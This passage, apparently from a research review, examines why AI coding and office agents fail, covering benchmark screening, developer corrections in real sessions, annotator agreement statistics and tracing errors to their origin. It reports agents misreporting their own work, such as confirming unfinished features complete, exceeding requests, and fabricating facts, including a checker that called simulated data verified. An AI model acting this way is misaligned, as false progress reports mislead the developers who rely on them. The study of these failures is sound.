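*CrossSWE* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 171 tasks that require matching changes in two or more repositories. GPT-6.1 Sol did best, completing 58.5%. The most common cause of failure was that the changes didn't fit together, for example because two programs expected data in different forms. This accounted for 44.2% of GPT-6.1 Sol's failures and 29% to 41% for the three other models with published figures. None of the paper's five failure categories covers missing knowledge.

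In one of these tasks, a login program and a network gateway have to agree on how to pass cookies to the browser. Chen and colleagues give the agent both repositories and describe how the two should work together. A new employee asked to fix the login program might not know that the gateway depended on it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that developers often have to find the relevant repositories themselves, and suggest adding irrelevant ones to future tests.

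## Failures in real work and under unstated requirements

Chen and colleagues gave the agent both repositories, which makes a test fairer but also removes something a new employee would have to find out. Similarly, when a task depends on a fact that only the project's team knew, benchmark makers routinely add the fact to the description or drop the task.

### How screening removes missing context

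SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 bug-repair tasks, is a well-documented case. Its tasks come from a larger benchmark, SWE-bench, which checks solutions with the tests developers wrote for their own fixes. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), 93 software developers checked 1,699 of the original tasks. Three developers rated each task separately, and the harshest rating counted. They flagged 38.3% of the tasks for vague descriptions and 61.1% for tests that might reject a valid solution. OpenAI discarded 68.3% of the tasks in all and says the filter was probably too strict.

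These figures imply that at least 31% of the tasks had both problems, so at least four in five tasks with vague descriptions also had a test that might reject a reasonable solution.

GPT-4o's best score was 16% on the original benchmark and 33.2% on the screened one, which gives a rough estimate of how many failures the flaws caused. Of every 100 original tasks, GPT-4o failed 84. Screening kept 32 of the 100. If GPT-4o solved a third of those, it must have failed about 63 of the 68 discarded tasks. At the same success rate, it would have failed only about 46 of the 68. The flaws therefore account for about 17 of the 84 failures, or a fifth. This estimate is probably a little high, because the screened set contains more easy tasks.

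### Unwritten rules and faulty tests

That fifth includes both defective tasks and tasks that depend on private context. The ratings don't distinguish the two, because they cover whether the description was clear and the tests were fair, but not who would have known a missing requirement. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether an experienced project member could have stated the requirement before anyone started on the fix.

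In one of OpenAI's examples, a user of scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, reported that a function ignored its "copy" setting. The test required a warning that the setting was obsolete, in the exact words the developers had chosen in a discussion the agent couldn't see. Nobody could have known the wording beforehand, so the task is defective. But a maintainer might have known that the project would rather retire an unused setting than make it work. An agent without that knowledge could still fail even if the test accepted any wording, and that failure would come from missing private context.

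The screening also missed many defective tasks. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a review of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the 138 tasks, the tests required particular implementation details, and in 18.8% they checked for features that the description didn't mention.

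In one pylint task, for example, the tests import a function called get_annotation, a name that isn't in the description. In a task from SymPy, a mathematics library, the original fix dealt with three bugs, and the tests check all three, but the description mentions only one. Both tasks are defective. Even a maintainer who knew about the other two SymPy bugs would have had no reason to fix them when asked only about the one in the description.

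The 59.4% amounts to 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. The older tools in Liu and colleagues' study of bug repair probably also failed most of these, so up to a quarter of the 329 issues they sampled from may have been defective. OpenAI recommended switching to a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. The website NeuronFeed reports that OpenAI later found serious flaws in about 30% of the new benchmark's 731 public tasks. Some of the flawed tasks' descriptions leave out requirements that the tests enforce.

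### Projects that the models already know

Brand and Denain, writing for the research group Epoch AI, describe SWE-bench Verified as limited to simple bug fixes in familiar open-source repositories. Models' training data includes material about these projects, which probably makes up for some of the context missing from the tasks.

One Django task requires a new parameter called edit_only, which the task description doesn't specify. While working on it, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added this parameter in about version 4.1. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. OpenAI treats this as contamination, meaning that the model had seen the answers in training. The Django example also suggests that a single missing fact can determine whether a run succeeds. An agent working on a company's private code couldn't recall such facts, because that code is not in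 the training data.

A benchmark built from real users' questions can still lose their context. *LiveAgentBench* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2026) uses questions collected from forums, social media and video sites. Most were open-ended, so annotators rewrote them until each had one short answer that would not change over time. This makes grading easy but probably removes anything that depended on the person asking. Manus, the best product tested, answered 35% of the questions correctly, compared with 69% for people. Li and colleagues note that agents struggled on unfamiliar websites because they lacked background knowledge that experience could supply, but they don't say how often this happened.

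### What developers correct in real sessions

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of real work. It covers 20,574 sessions in 1,639 repositories, from September 2024 to April 2026, in which developers worked with coding agents such as Cursor and Claude Code. The developers had chosen to make their logs public.

Tang and colleagues looked for moments when a developer corrected the agent or objected to what it did. GPT-5.4 read the sessions and proposed 29,896 such episodes, with quotations as evidence. In a second pass, it discarded those the quotations didn't support, leaving 16,118. Two experts checked 200 of these and accepted 93% as genuine.

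Two researchers built the codebook by open coding, starting with 100 episodes. GPT-5.4 used the finished codebook to label every episode with what went wrong and why. An episode can have more than one label, so the percentages in both tables add up to more than 100.

| What went wrong | Share of episodes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Broke a stated constraint | 38.3% | Turned a minimal database change into a full migration |
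| Misread the developer's intent | 27.0% | Built endless scrolling when the developer wanted separate pages |
| Misreported its own work | 22.6% | Confirmed that a feature was complete when a database column was missing |
| Wrote faulty code | 17.8% | Added a test that expected the wrong year |
| Misdiagnosed the project | 11.6% | Blamed outdated settings for errors in the current code |
| Went beyond the request | 10.2% | Changed a slide's format when asked why it was in landscape |
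| Ran a faulty command | 2.9% | Joined commands in a way that the Windows shell rejects |

The causes are more useful for sorting by missing information.

| Cause | Share of episodes | Definition | Likely class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-following failure | 36.5% | Ignores a clear instruction for no visible reason | Unused information |
| Cannot determine | 26.9% | The log doesn't show the cause | Can't tell |
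| Underspecified instruction | 15.4% | Fills a gap in the request wrongly | Unsought information |
| Premature action | 11.1% | Acts before checking the state of the project | Unsought information |
| Scope overreach | 9.5% | Knowingly does more than the request | Reasoning or execution |
| Context loss | 4.3% | Drops something established earlier in the session | Unused information |
| Default-driven override | 2.4% | Follows its usual practice against a stated preference | Unused information |

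In up to 43% of the episodes, the developer had already told the agent what it needed to know. These episodes fit Greenblatt's view.

Underspecified instructions count as unsought information because the developer was in the conversation and could have answered questions. In the scrolling example, the developer had asked only whether the list could have pages. One question would have settled what that meant, but an agent that had worked with this developer for months might not have needed to ask. Cases like this plausibly belong in the wide share. The upper limit is 53%, which includes all of them, all the premature actions and every undetermined case.

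Tang and colleagues could not determine the cause of about half of the faulty implementations and half of the false progress reports. When a developer only writes that the program still crashes, the log doesn't show whether the agent lacked a fact or made a slip. If private context were the only cause of all the undetermined cases, the narrow share would be 26.9%. The true figure is probably much lower, but we can't tell from the study how much lower.

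### What the session logs leave out

The second pass may also have removed some failures caused by private context. It discarded about 1,200 proposed episodes because the claim depended on facts about the project that the quotations didn't show. If all of them were added back, they would make up 7% of the total. Many were probably not failures, since the category includes cases where GPT-5.4 had treated a value in the code as wrong without evidence.

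Other failures never reach the logs, such as small mistakes that developers fix themselves without mentioning them. Tang and colleagues also acknowledge that their data underrepresents private projects and work inside organisations, which probably have more unwritten rules than public repositories.

The episodes are also not the same as failed runs. In 90.5% of them, the only visible loss was the developer's effort and trust, and many of these sessions may have ended well. The percentages therefore describe what developers have to correct. This is closer to Patel's complaint than a benchmark score is, but it is hard to compare with benchmark scores.

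### Repeated mistakes and changes over time

Tang and colleagues found that a session had a 52% chance of containing a correction if the previous session in the same repository had one, compared with 34% if it didn't. This could be because agents forget what they learn about a project and repeat their mistakes, but it could also reflect difficult projects or demanding developers.

The pattern for faulty commands is harder to explain that way. Among pairs of consecutive sessions that both contained corrections, a faulty command in the second session was about four times as likely as usual when the first had one. The Windows shell is a plausible example, because the project's computer stays the same but each new session starts with no information about it. A deployed learner could avoid the second mistake with a one-line note. But faulty commands make up only 2.9% of the episodes. Faulty code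 is much more common, and it was 1.6 times as likely as usual in the second session when the first had it.

Patel's argument also suggests that missing context should cause a growing share of failures as models improve. The trend from February 2025 to April 2026 doesn't clearly support this. Corrections became less frequent overall. The share involving broken constraints or false progress reports grew, while the share involving misdiagnosed projects, the category that most resembles unfamiliarity with a codebase, shrank. Misread intent showed no clear trend within either code editors or the command line. The tools and the people using them changed over the same period, so better models may not explain these shifts.

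### Requirements revealed one at a time

*SWE-INTERACT* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) tests more directly what happens when a developer leaves things out. It takes 75 tasks from three coding benchmarks and replaces the full task descriptions with a simulated developer. This developer is modelled on the most common type of user in one of Tang and colleagues' two datasets, who is brief, casual and exacting about details. The developer starts with a vague request, inspects the agent's code after each revision, and raises one missing requirement at a time.

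Claude Opus 4.8 completed 50.7% of the tasks with the full description and 26.7% with the simulated developer. GPT-5.5 dropped from 48.0% to 24.7%. Feng and colleagues instead found better results when requirements arrived in stages. The two studies use different tasks and simulate the user differently, so it isn't clear which result is more typical of real work.

GPT-5.5 then labelled 287 of the failed runs, often with more than one label. The shares below are shares of labels.

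| Failure mode | Approximate share | Likely class |
|---|---|---|
| Technical bug | A third | Reasoning or execution |
| Forgotten requirement | A third | Unused information |
| Misinterpretation or bad assumption | 14% | Unused or unsought information |
| Requirement never revealed | 12% | Unsought information or defective task |
| New change broke earlier work | Most of the rest | Reasoning or execution |

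The 12% looks like the best candidate for private context, since the agent never received the requirement. Raghavendra and colleagues treat these cases as probable benchmark errors, in which the simulated developer should have mentioned the requirement but didn't. In their example, the agent wrote a function that checks web addresses against a list of allowed sites. To pass the tests, the function also had to work when called without a list, by using a built-in one that the developer had never mentioned.

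The failure counts as unsought information if the requirement was in the simulated developer's brief, because the agent could have asked about it. Otherwise, the task is defective. Some agents also stopped too soon. Kimi K2.6 usually submitted its work after the first correction, before the developer had raised the remaining points. With a real colleague who had more to say, those points would not be private context.

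The results with the full description help limit how much failure the missing information could explain. Opus 4.8 failed 49% of the tasks with every requirement spelled out and 73% when the simulated developer revealed the requirements gradually. If it would also have failed that 49% with the simulated developer, the gradual reveal accounts for about a third of its failures in that setting. The same calculation gives about 3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Even the one-third figure is an upper limit, because agents also forget requirements and break working code during longer sessions.

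Agents could also have found much of the missing information themselves. In one task, the developer asked for a library catalogue to match imported authors by their identifiers on other sites. A scoring model compared each agent's first plan with the full list of requirements. GPT-5.5's plan covered 96% of them by weight and Gemini 3.5 Flash's covered 19%, although both started from the same short message and the same code. The scoring was generous, but the size of the gap suggests that GPT-5.5 worked out most of the requirements from the message and the code.

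### Unstated requirements in office work

*π-BENCH* (2026) tests agents in a setting closer to deployment, where they can learn from earlier sessions. It simulates five users, including a law trainee and a pharmacist, who each give an agent 20 tasks in a row. The 100 tasks contain 524 hidden intents, which are requirements missing from the user's first message, such as a file format agreed in an earlier session. The benchmark excludes private context by design, because the agent can always infer a hidden intent from earlier sessions or files, or ask the user about it.

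If the agent neither meets a hidden requirement nor asks about it, the simulated user eventually states it. Across nine models, users had to do this for 26% to 47% of the requirements. Agents asked a well-aimed question about only 8% to 12%. On legal handovers, they met 84% of the criteria for the finished work but dealt with only 38% of the hidden requirements unprompted. They could draft the document, but the user often had to point out missing materials and next steps.

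The researchers also removed earlier sessions to measure what the agents gained from them, testing three models on the last task in each group of closely related tasks. The share of hidden requirements that agents handled without being told fell by 9.5 percentage points on average, but the quality of the finished work fell by only 2.5, so the earlier sessions mostly saved the user from repeating things. Quality would probably fall more if nobody were there to correct the agent.

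Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) built the 94 tasks in *AlphaEval* from the work of seven real companies and deliberately left the companies' original requests vague. They spent about a month with each company finding out what it wanted. One company first said it needed to convert Word documents into a data format. In meetings, the researchers learned that the job also meant working out the phases of a clinical trial, the rules that trigger each visit and the limits on the data. They found that practitioners often leave out requirements that seem obvious to them, which is the kind of knowledge Patel has in mind.

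The best combination, Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, scored 64 out of 100. Lu and colleagues describe six failure modes.

| Failure mode | Example | Likely class |
|---|---|---|
| Cascading error | A wrong start date shifts every later visit in a clinical trial | Reasoning or execution |
| Poor subjective judgment | The agent can't recognise leadership potential in a CV | Private context or reasoning |
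| Failed information retrieval | The agent reports an old funding round as the latest | Unsought information or public knowledge gap |
| Contradiction between sections | A report gives two different sizes for the same market | Reasoning or execution |
| Misinterpreted constraint | A purchasing plan meets the stated goals and breaks an unstated one | Can't tell |
| Wrong format | The analysis is sound but the company's next system can't use it | Can't tell |

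They break down only the third mode by percentage, and only for research on the technology industry. Although the missing facts were public, about 35% of those failures came from searches that found related material but not the right source, and about 30% came from outdated facts that the model stated confidently.

Hiring is the most interesting case for private context. In one task, the agent had to pick six of 24 applicants for an internship using criteria that included a passion for new technology, and the grader compared its choice with the company's interview list. No combination scored above 39 on the hiring tasks, and scores were two to three times as high on tasks with measurable criteria as on those that required overall judgment. An experienced recruiter would know what the company really looks for but may never have written it down. However, Lu and colleagues don't report how often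 a second recruiter at the same company would choose the same people. If recruiters often disagree, part of the low score reflects arbitrary choices that nobody could learn.

Unstated constraints caused less trouble in purchasing, where two products running Opus 4.6 scored 88 even though the requests left some constraints out. The agents could probably infer most of these constraints, because they should have failed too if the information had been unavailable.

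### Expected more often than measured

In 2025, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, published *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, the trial people cite most often on unwritten project knowledge. It measured how long tasks took and did not count failures. Sixteen developers completed 246 tasks in projects they had worked on for an average of five years, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI tools for each task. The developers expected AI to make them 24% faster, but they took 19% longer with it.

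METR lists implicit repository context among five factors that probably contributed to the 19% slowdown, because developers reported that the AI did not use important knowledge they had about the project. The other four are the developers' familiarity with the code, the projects' size and complexity, unreliable AI output and overoptimism about the tools. The trial can't show how much each factor contributed. It also used tools from early 2025, which current agents have far surpassed.

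Unstated requirements are measurably more common in real work than on screened benchmarks. They account for 15.4% of the corrections in the sessions Tang and colleagues studied, while SWE-bench Verified was screened to remove them entirely. Private context is also expected to be more common in real work, but these studies did not measure it. None of them has a category for information the agent could not access, and in most of them a real or simulated person was available to answer questions.

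That availability may not last as people leave agents to work alone for longer, such as overnight. To measure the difference, researchers could ask developers after each correction who knew the missing fact, whether anyone had written it down, and whether someone would have answered in time.

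## How far annotators agree

Every share in the previous sections depends on someone's judgment about why a run failed, and a second reader might have judged differently. To measure this, researchers have two or more people label the same runs separately, and usually report Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of cases on which the annotators agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance if each kept the same mix of labels but assigned them at random.

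### Why 94% agreement gives a kappa of 0.77

Cemri and colleagues used OpenAI's o1 model for most of the MAST labels. Measured against human labels, o1 had an accuracy of 94% and a kappa of 0.77. Rearranging the formula gives the chance agreement:

p_e = (0.94 − 0.77) / (1 − 0.77) ≈ 0.74

Chance agreement is this high because o1 decides separately whether each mode is present, and most modes are absent from most runs. It found 77% of the labels that humans had assigned (its recall), and humans shared 83% of the labels it assigned (its precision). Roughly these counts per 1,000 decisions would produce the published figures:

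| | Humans: present | Humans: absent |
|---|---|---|
| o1: present | 120 | 24 |
| o1: absent | 36 | 820 |

A program that always answered "absent" would be right in 84% of these decisions but have a kappa of 0. Kappa is also more sensitive than accuracy to differences in quality. Without worked examples in the prompt, o1's accuracy fell only to 89%, but its kappa fell to 0.58.

Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to three or more annotators by using the average agreement between pairs. Krippendorff's alpha compares the observed disagreement with the disagreement expected by chance, and works even if some annotators skip some cases. Both use the same scale as Cohen's kappa. Under a common rule of thumb, values from 0.61 to 0.80 count as "substantial" agreement and those from 0.21 to 0.40 as "fair".

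### Agreement on steps and categories

Several datasets from 2026 add to the figures already given. In *TrajAudit* (Wang, Xie and Huo, 2026), two people marked the earliest decisive error in 102 failed coding runs. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents TraceElephant, 220 failed runs in which three annotators named the responsible agent and step. In *Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026), three people labeled 536 failed runs on web tasks. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) covers customer service and coding, and *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) covers research projects.

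| Study | What annotators labelled | Agreement | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cemri and colleagues | Failure modes | κ 0.88 | Final rounds, with discussion between rounds |
| Cemri and colleagues | Failure modes in two unseen systems | κ 0.79 | Codebook already finished |
| *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* | Failure types | κ 0.85 | Last of five rounds |
| Liu and colleagues | Failure modes and decisive step | κ 0.72–0.77 | Two annotators per issue |
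| Zhao and colleagues | "Key" labels | κ 0.78–0.94 | Both annotators had the same model-written draft |
| Wang and colleagues | Decisive step | κ 0.78 | Before discussion |
| Chen and colleagues | Responsible agent | α 0.72 | Before discussion |
| Chen and colleagues | Decisive step | α 0.64 | Before discussion |
| *TRAJDEBUG* | Decisive step, customer service | Fleiss' κ 0.91 | Three annotators per run |
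| *TRAJDEBUG* | Decisive step, coding | Fleiss' κ 0.67 | Three annotators per run |
| *TRAJDEBUG* | "Reference category" of the error | "Fair" for both | Three annotators per run |
| Luan and colleagues | Primary category | Fleiss' κ 0.62 | Before a fourth person's review |

The same kappa can reflect very different levels of raw agreement. Runs in the *TrajAudit* dataset average about 50 steps, so two people would rarely pick the same step by chance. A kappa of 0.78 there means they chose the same step in nearly 80% of runs. For o1, a kappa of 0.77 corresponded to 94% agreement.

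Raw agreement can overstate how well annotators agree on broad categories. In Luan and colleagues' study, pairs of annotators chose the same primary category in 90% of cases, but chance alone would have produced 73%. *CUADebug* (2026), a study of agents that operate a computer through its screen, reports raw agreement of 94.6% on the top-level category and 85.8% on the step. The category may still be harder to judge than the step, because the raw figures don't show how much of the agreement came from one category being very common.

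The three annotators in *TRAJDEBUG* mostly agreed on where a run went wrong but only fairly well on the category. At least two of them chose the same category for 98% of the customer-service runs and 92% of the coding runs, but with four equally common categories, at least two would match by chance in 62.5% of runs. A majority label therefore doesn't show that the category is clear.

*Repair or Resample?* reports chance agreement of 73% on primary categories, which implies that its three annotators gave one category about 84% of their primary labels. In the final dataset, however, the largest primary category accounts for only 38% of primary labels. To produce that change, a fourth annotator, who made the final decisions, would have had to override at least 46% of the original primary labels. By the paper's counts of unchanged labels, at most 42% could have been overridden, so at least one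 of the published figures seems to be wrong.

### What makes agreement look too high

The highest MAST agreement figure comes from annotators who had just discussed their disagreements and rewritten the definitions to remove them. This is a sensible way to improve a codebook, but the resulting figure measures agreement among three trained colleagues. A new reader with only the written definitions would probably agree with them less. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* has the same limitation. Three experts labelled a sample of 50 runs, revised the categories and repeated the process until they reached a consensus. The description suggests that they relabelled the same 50 runs, in which case they may also have remembered their earlier decisions.

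The MAST sample was also very small, with only 70 decisions per round (five runs times 14 modes). If modes were as rare there as in the check of o1, a kappa of 0.88 means two annotators disagreed on only about two of the 70, and two more disagreements would have lowered it to about 0.77. The released human labels cover 21 runs, 15 of them from these rounds, which probably leaves six for the test on unseen systems. Even with 536 runs, Luan and colleagues' score of 0.62 has a 95% interval of 0.55 to 0.69.

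Annotators who work from the same draft can agree more often without judging the runs alike. Suppose the two annotators in Zhao and colleagues' study both accepted the draft's root cause without checking it in 70% of runs and agreed on half of the rest. They would agree on 85% of runs, and with the study's mix of root causes, their kappa would be about 0.81. If they had worked without a draft and agreed on half of all runs, their kappa would be about 0.38. The annotators may well have checked the draft much more carefully, but a high kappa can't show that they did. It would help if a second pair of annotators labeled some of the runs without the draft.

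Removing difficult runs has a similar effect. Wang and colleagues began with 500 runs and dropped 88 with ambiguous task descriptions and another 48 whose tests checked requirements that the description didn't mention. They then kept only the 102 runs with exactly one failing test, since several failing tests might have several causes. Their 0.78 therefore comes from unusually clear cases, and the screening removed many of the runs most likely to involve defective tasks or private context. In contrast, the 110 coding runs that *TRAJDEBUG*'s annotators first labelled included some on which each of the three annotators chose a different step, which may partly explain the lower figure.

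It is hard to judge how much data the TraceElephant figures are based on. Chen and colleagues write that they divided the runs evenly among three annotators, which suggests one annotator per run. But measuring agreement requires at least two independent labels for the same run, so some runs must have been labeled more than once. The number of such runs isn't in their description.

Some agreement figures also understate how much annotators agree about causes. Two people who choose neighbouring steps for the same mistake count as disagreeing completely on the step, though they may give the same explanation. An alpha of 0.64 for steps doesn't mean that annotators would disagree as often about whether the agent lacked a fact.

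### Missing knowledge or bad reasoning?

For the study of missing context, annotators most need to agree on whether an agent lacked a fact or reasoned badly with what it had. An overall kappa can be high even if they can't tell these apart. In this invented example, annotators A and B each label 100 failures:

| | B: broken requirement | B: tool error | B: bad reasoning | B: missing knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
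| A: broken requirement | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A: tool error | 0 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| A: bad reasoning | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| A: missing knowledge | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The annotators agree on 80 of the 100 failures. Chance agreement is 26%, so kappa is (0.80 − 0.26) / (1 − 0.26) = 0.73, about the same as in Liu and colleagues' study. But on the 40 failures that involve bad reasoning or missing knowledge, they agree no more often than if they had tossed coins.

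The percentages also hide the problem, because both annotators attribute exactly 20% of failures to missing knowledge. Both choose it for only 10 failures, half of each annotator's total, and at least one chooses it for 30. Kappa calculated only on whether each failure involved missing knowledge is 0.375, which would have revealed the weak agreement.

None of the studies in the table reports agreement on this boundary. Liu and colleagues measured agreement on failure modes and the decisive step, but reported no separate figure for their split of the causes into reasoning, knowledge and environment. Careful readers could easily disagree about some cases. In the Django task with the PostgreSQL settings, where a second agent running the same model corrected the mistake, one annotator could attribute the mistake to missing knowledge and another to a failure to think hard enough.

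Zhao and colleagues report a range of kappas for their labels as a group, so we don't know the kappa for the root cause label. If it was 0.78, the annotators disagreed on the root cause of about 18% of runs before discussion. In the worst case, every disagreement was about whether the run had a knowledge gap. Both annotators would then have found a gap in the same 15% of runs, and at least one would have found a gap in 33%, compared with the published 24.0%. If the kappa was 0.94, those two figures would be 22% and 26%.

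Luan and colleagues made their categories by merging some MAST modes and adapting others. They report agreement for each category, which is more useful, but the categories don't separate knowledge from reasoning either.

| Category | MAST modes it came from | Fleiss' κ |
|---|---|---|
| Broken task constraint | Disobey task specification | 0.70 |
| Repeated or stalled progress | Step repetition, unaware of termination conditions | 0.37 |
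| Unresolved runtime condition | Fail to ask for clarification, task derailment | 0.72 |
| Plan, action and outcome don't match | Reasoning-action mismatch | 0.69 |

Failing to ask for clarification is the MAST failure mode closest to missing information, but here it shares a category with drifting off the task and tool or context failures. So annotators can agree that something was unresolved without agreeing on whether the agent lacked a fact.

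The category with the weakest agreement matters for MAST because step repetition and not knowing when to stop make up 28% of all MAST labels. Luan and colleagues told their annotators to count repetition in this category only after the run had shown that the plan couldn't work, so a first failed action or one justified retry didn't count. The annotators still disagreed about when a run had shown this. The fourth annotator added the category to 86 runs in which none of the first three had chosen it.

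Better instructions can't settle whether a failure counts as unused information if the log omits what the agent read. Chen and colleagues re-examined the 184 runs in Who&When, which record what agents wrote but not the full input behind each message. They judged that in at least 21% of cases, developers couldn't reliably find the cause from such logs. This gap is serious for classifying missing-context failures, because annotators need to know whether a fact was in the input to tell unused information from every other class.

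TraceElephant records the inputs, but its definition of the decisive step can also hide the fact that an agent lacked information. If one agent makes up a fact and a second agent assigned to check it misses the error, the annotators blame the second agent, because the team could still have recovered until then. Even if the annotators agreed perfectly that the check was the decisive step, the label would not record that the first agent lacked the fact.

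### How reliable are language models as annotators?

The kappa between o1 and human annotators on MAST labels was 0.77, close to the 0.79 between human annotators on unseen systems. Both figures come from few runs, and an average over 14 failure modes can be high even when agreement on the rare ones is poor.

The counts per 1,000 decisions imply about two labels per run and one false label in every three runs. If o1 spread its false labels evenly over the 14 modes, it would wrongly assign each mode in about 2.4% of runs. "Information withholding" has 0.85% of all labels, which puts it in about 1.7% of runs, so random errors could account for every one of those labels. "Fail to ask for clarification" has 6.8% of labels, which puts it in about 14% of runs, and roughly a sixth of those labels would be false. But o1 probably makes more mistakes on some modes than others, so the 6.8% share could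 be too high or too low.

Newer models often disagree with one another about the decisive step. The three that voted on the *ReCast* runs were GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Luan and colleagues' three human annotators agreed much more often:

| | Three models, 1,496 runs | Three people, 536 runs |
|---|---|---|
| All chose the same step | 766 (51%) | 396 (74%) |
| Two chose the same step | 346 (23%) | 118 (22%) |
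| No majority | 384 (26%) | 22 (4%) |

The gap is large, though the comparison is rough because the runs differ and the people had practised on examples with known answers. *ReCast* also counts a vote as unanimous when all the valid answers match, so some of the 766 may come from fewer than three models.

Unanimous annotators can also be wrong. In Luan and colleagues' study, three annotators gave identical complete labels to 210 runs, but a fourth changed 23 of them after reviewing the evidence. Nobody manually reviewed the 766 runs with unanimous labels in *ReCast*.

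Models agree even less on the kind of failure. *BenchTrace* (2026) compared labels from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on six tasks, counting only failures that both models had marked as central and located in roughly the same steps. Kappa for the failure mode ranged from 0.23 to 0.64. The researchers attribute the low values partly to more complicated category lists. Human experts settled the conflicts.

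*ATBench* (2026), which covers unsafe agent behaviour, compares people and models on the same type of label. Three graduate students separately labelled 50 unsafe runs and matched the final failure mode label in 67% of cases on average. They matched the labels for the source of the risk and the harm it could cause in 85% of cases each. The best model identified the failure mode in 16.5% of cases across the benchmark. The researchers say that some failure modes are close in meaning, which would explain the students' mistakes but only some of the models'.

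### Current accuracy on Who&When

Who&When has become the standard test of whether an automatic method can find the step that human annotators chose. Its short runs come from automatically assembled teams, and its long ones from Magentic-One. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) and *ReCast*, both published in October 2026, report results on it.

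| Method | Short runs | Long runs | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random step | 16.4% | 5.7% | *ReCast* |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, whole run at once | 27.4% | 18.4% | *ReCast* |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, one step at a time | 32.0% | 19.0% | *ReCast* |
| ReCast | 45.4% | 33.3% | *ReCast* |
| SOAP | 47.6% | 34.5% | Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues |

The two best methods, ReCast and SOAP, feed the run through a model and analyse its internal activity at each step, rather than prompting a model to identify the error. ReCast learns from labelled runs which patterns mark a decisive error. SOAP builds its scores without labelled steps. It finds steps whose activity differs from the usual pattern, then shifts some of the blame from suspicious later steps to the earlier ones they depend on.

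SOAP's lead over ReCast means little, because Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues tested on half of the dataset, about 63 short runs and 29 long ones. One long run changes the result for long runs by more than three percentage points. Models released since July 2026 may also do better than GPT-5.6 Luna.

Some of the apparent errors may be faults in the human labels, since Chen and colleagues found many of the logs inadequate. Accuracy is much higher on Who&When Pro, a separate dataset whose makers know where each error is because they inserted it into a successful run. GPT-5.6 Luna found the right step in 64% of these runs and ReCast in 91%. But these runs average only six steps, and a random guess is right 26% of the time, so better labels explain only part of the improvement.

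More complete logs also help. On TraceElephant, an agent built on GPT-4o that could look through the log named the correct step in 30% of runs with the full log, 19% without the inputs, and 17% without the inputs or the system description. With the full log, it named the responsible agent in 66% of runs.

Accuracy also depends on when the error happened. In the Magentic-One runs in TraceElephant, the method found 52% of the decisive errors that occurred in the last third of a run, 19% of those in the middle third and 8% of those in the first. Early mistakes often look reasonable until their consequences appear, and the later failed attempts attract more attention. In Zhao and colleagues' terminal runs, the median decisive error came at step 7, about a quarter of the way through a typical failed run. An agent that starts with a wrong assumption about a workplace will often go wrong early too,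 so automatic annotators may be least reliable on failures caused by missing context.

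## Whether the labelled cause is the real one

Annotators can agree on a label and still be wrong about why a run failed, especially if the log leaves out what the agent didn't know. To check the label, researchers can reread the run and trace the error back to where it started, or restart the run just before the supposed error and change one thing.

### Tracing errors back to their origin

For *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Claude followed a written protocol to read 95 failed runs, 88 of them from Who&When. A separate copy of the model read each run in full, without the human labels, and recorded the earliest fault whose consequences reached the final failure. The last column of the table applies the sorting rule for missing information.

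| Kind of origin | Runs | Share | Definition | Likely class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong decision | 40 | 42% | Chose badly although the information was adequate | Reasoning or execution |
| Fabrication | 25 | 26% | Asserted a fact or result it had never observed | Can't tell |
| Misread observation | 10 | 11% | Misread or dropped something in its input | Unused information |
| Coordination | 8 | 8% | Garbled a handover between agents | Unused information |
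| Interface | 7 | 7% | Fault in a tool | Can't tell |
| Defective brief | 4 | 4% | Faulty task description that the agent couldn't have seen through | Defective task or private context |
| Environment | 1 | 1% | Fault in an external system | Can't tell |

Fabrications are the hardest to classify, because agents often make something up when they lack information. In some runs, an agent gave a tool the placeholder "YOUR_GOOGLE_MAPS_API_KEY" instead of a real access key, and the tool reported success. A real key would normally come from the user or an employer, so such a failure could involve private context. Few of the other fabrications are likely to involve it, because most of these tasks are questions with public answers.

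In 68 runs (the 72% mentioned earlier), evidence against the error appeared in the trajectory before the failure. Agents never mentioned it in 41 of these runs, acknowledged it but carried on in 19, and acted on it in only 7. One checking agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

However, only 32 runs, about a third of the total, already contained the contrary evidence when the error occurred. In the other 36 runs with such evidence, it appeared afterwards. The 72% therefore measures how often agents had a chance to recover, and it overstates how often they ignored contrary evidence when they made the error.

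Claude gave 44 runs MAST's "incorrect verification" label. The errors in these runs began as 16 wrong decisions, 16 fabrications, 6 garbled handovers, 4 misread observations and 2 defective briefs. In each run a checker approved something wrong, but the check needed to catch the error depends on how it began. For example, catching a fabrication requires asking for a source, while catching a garbled handover requires going back to the user's request.

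In 40 of the 88 Who&When runs, Claude traced the failure to the same step that the human annotators had marked as decisive. In 37 it traced the failure to an earlier step, a median of three steps before the marked one, usually because the plan or list of facts already contained a wrong assumption that the marked step acted on. The researchers see no conflict, because they treat finding a failure's origin and finding its decisive step as different questions. This seems too generous to the human labels. The decisive step in Who&When is supposed to be the earliest error whose correction would have saved the run, and correcting the assumption might well have done that.

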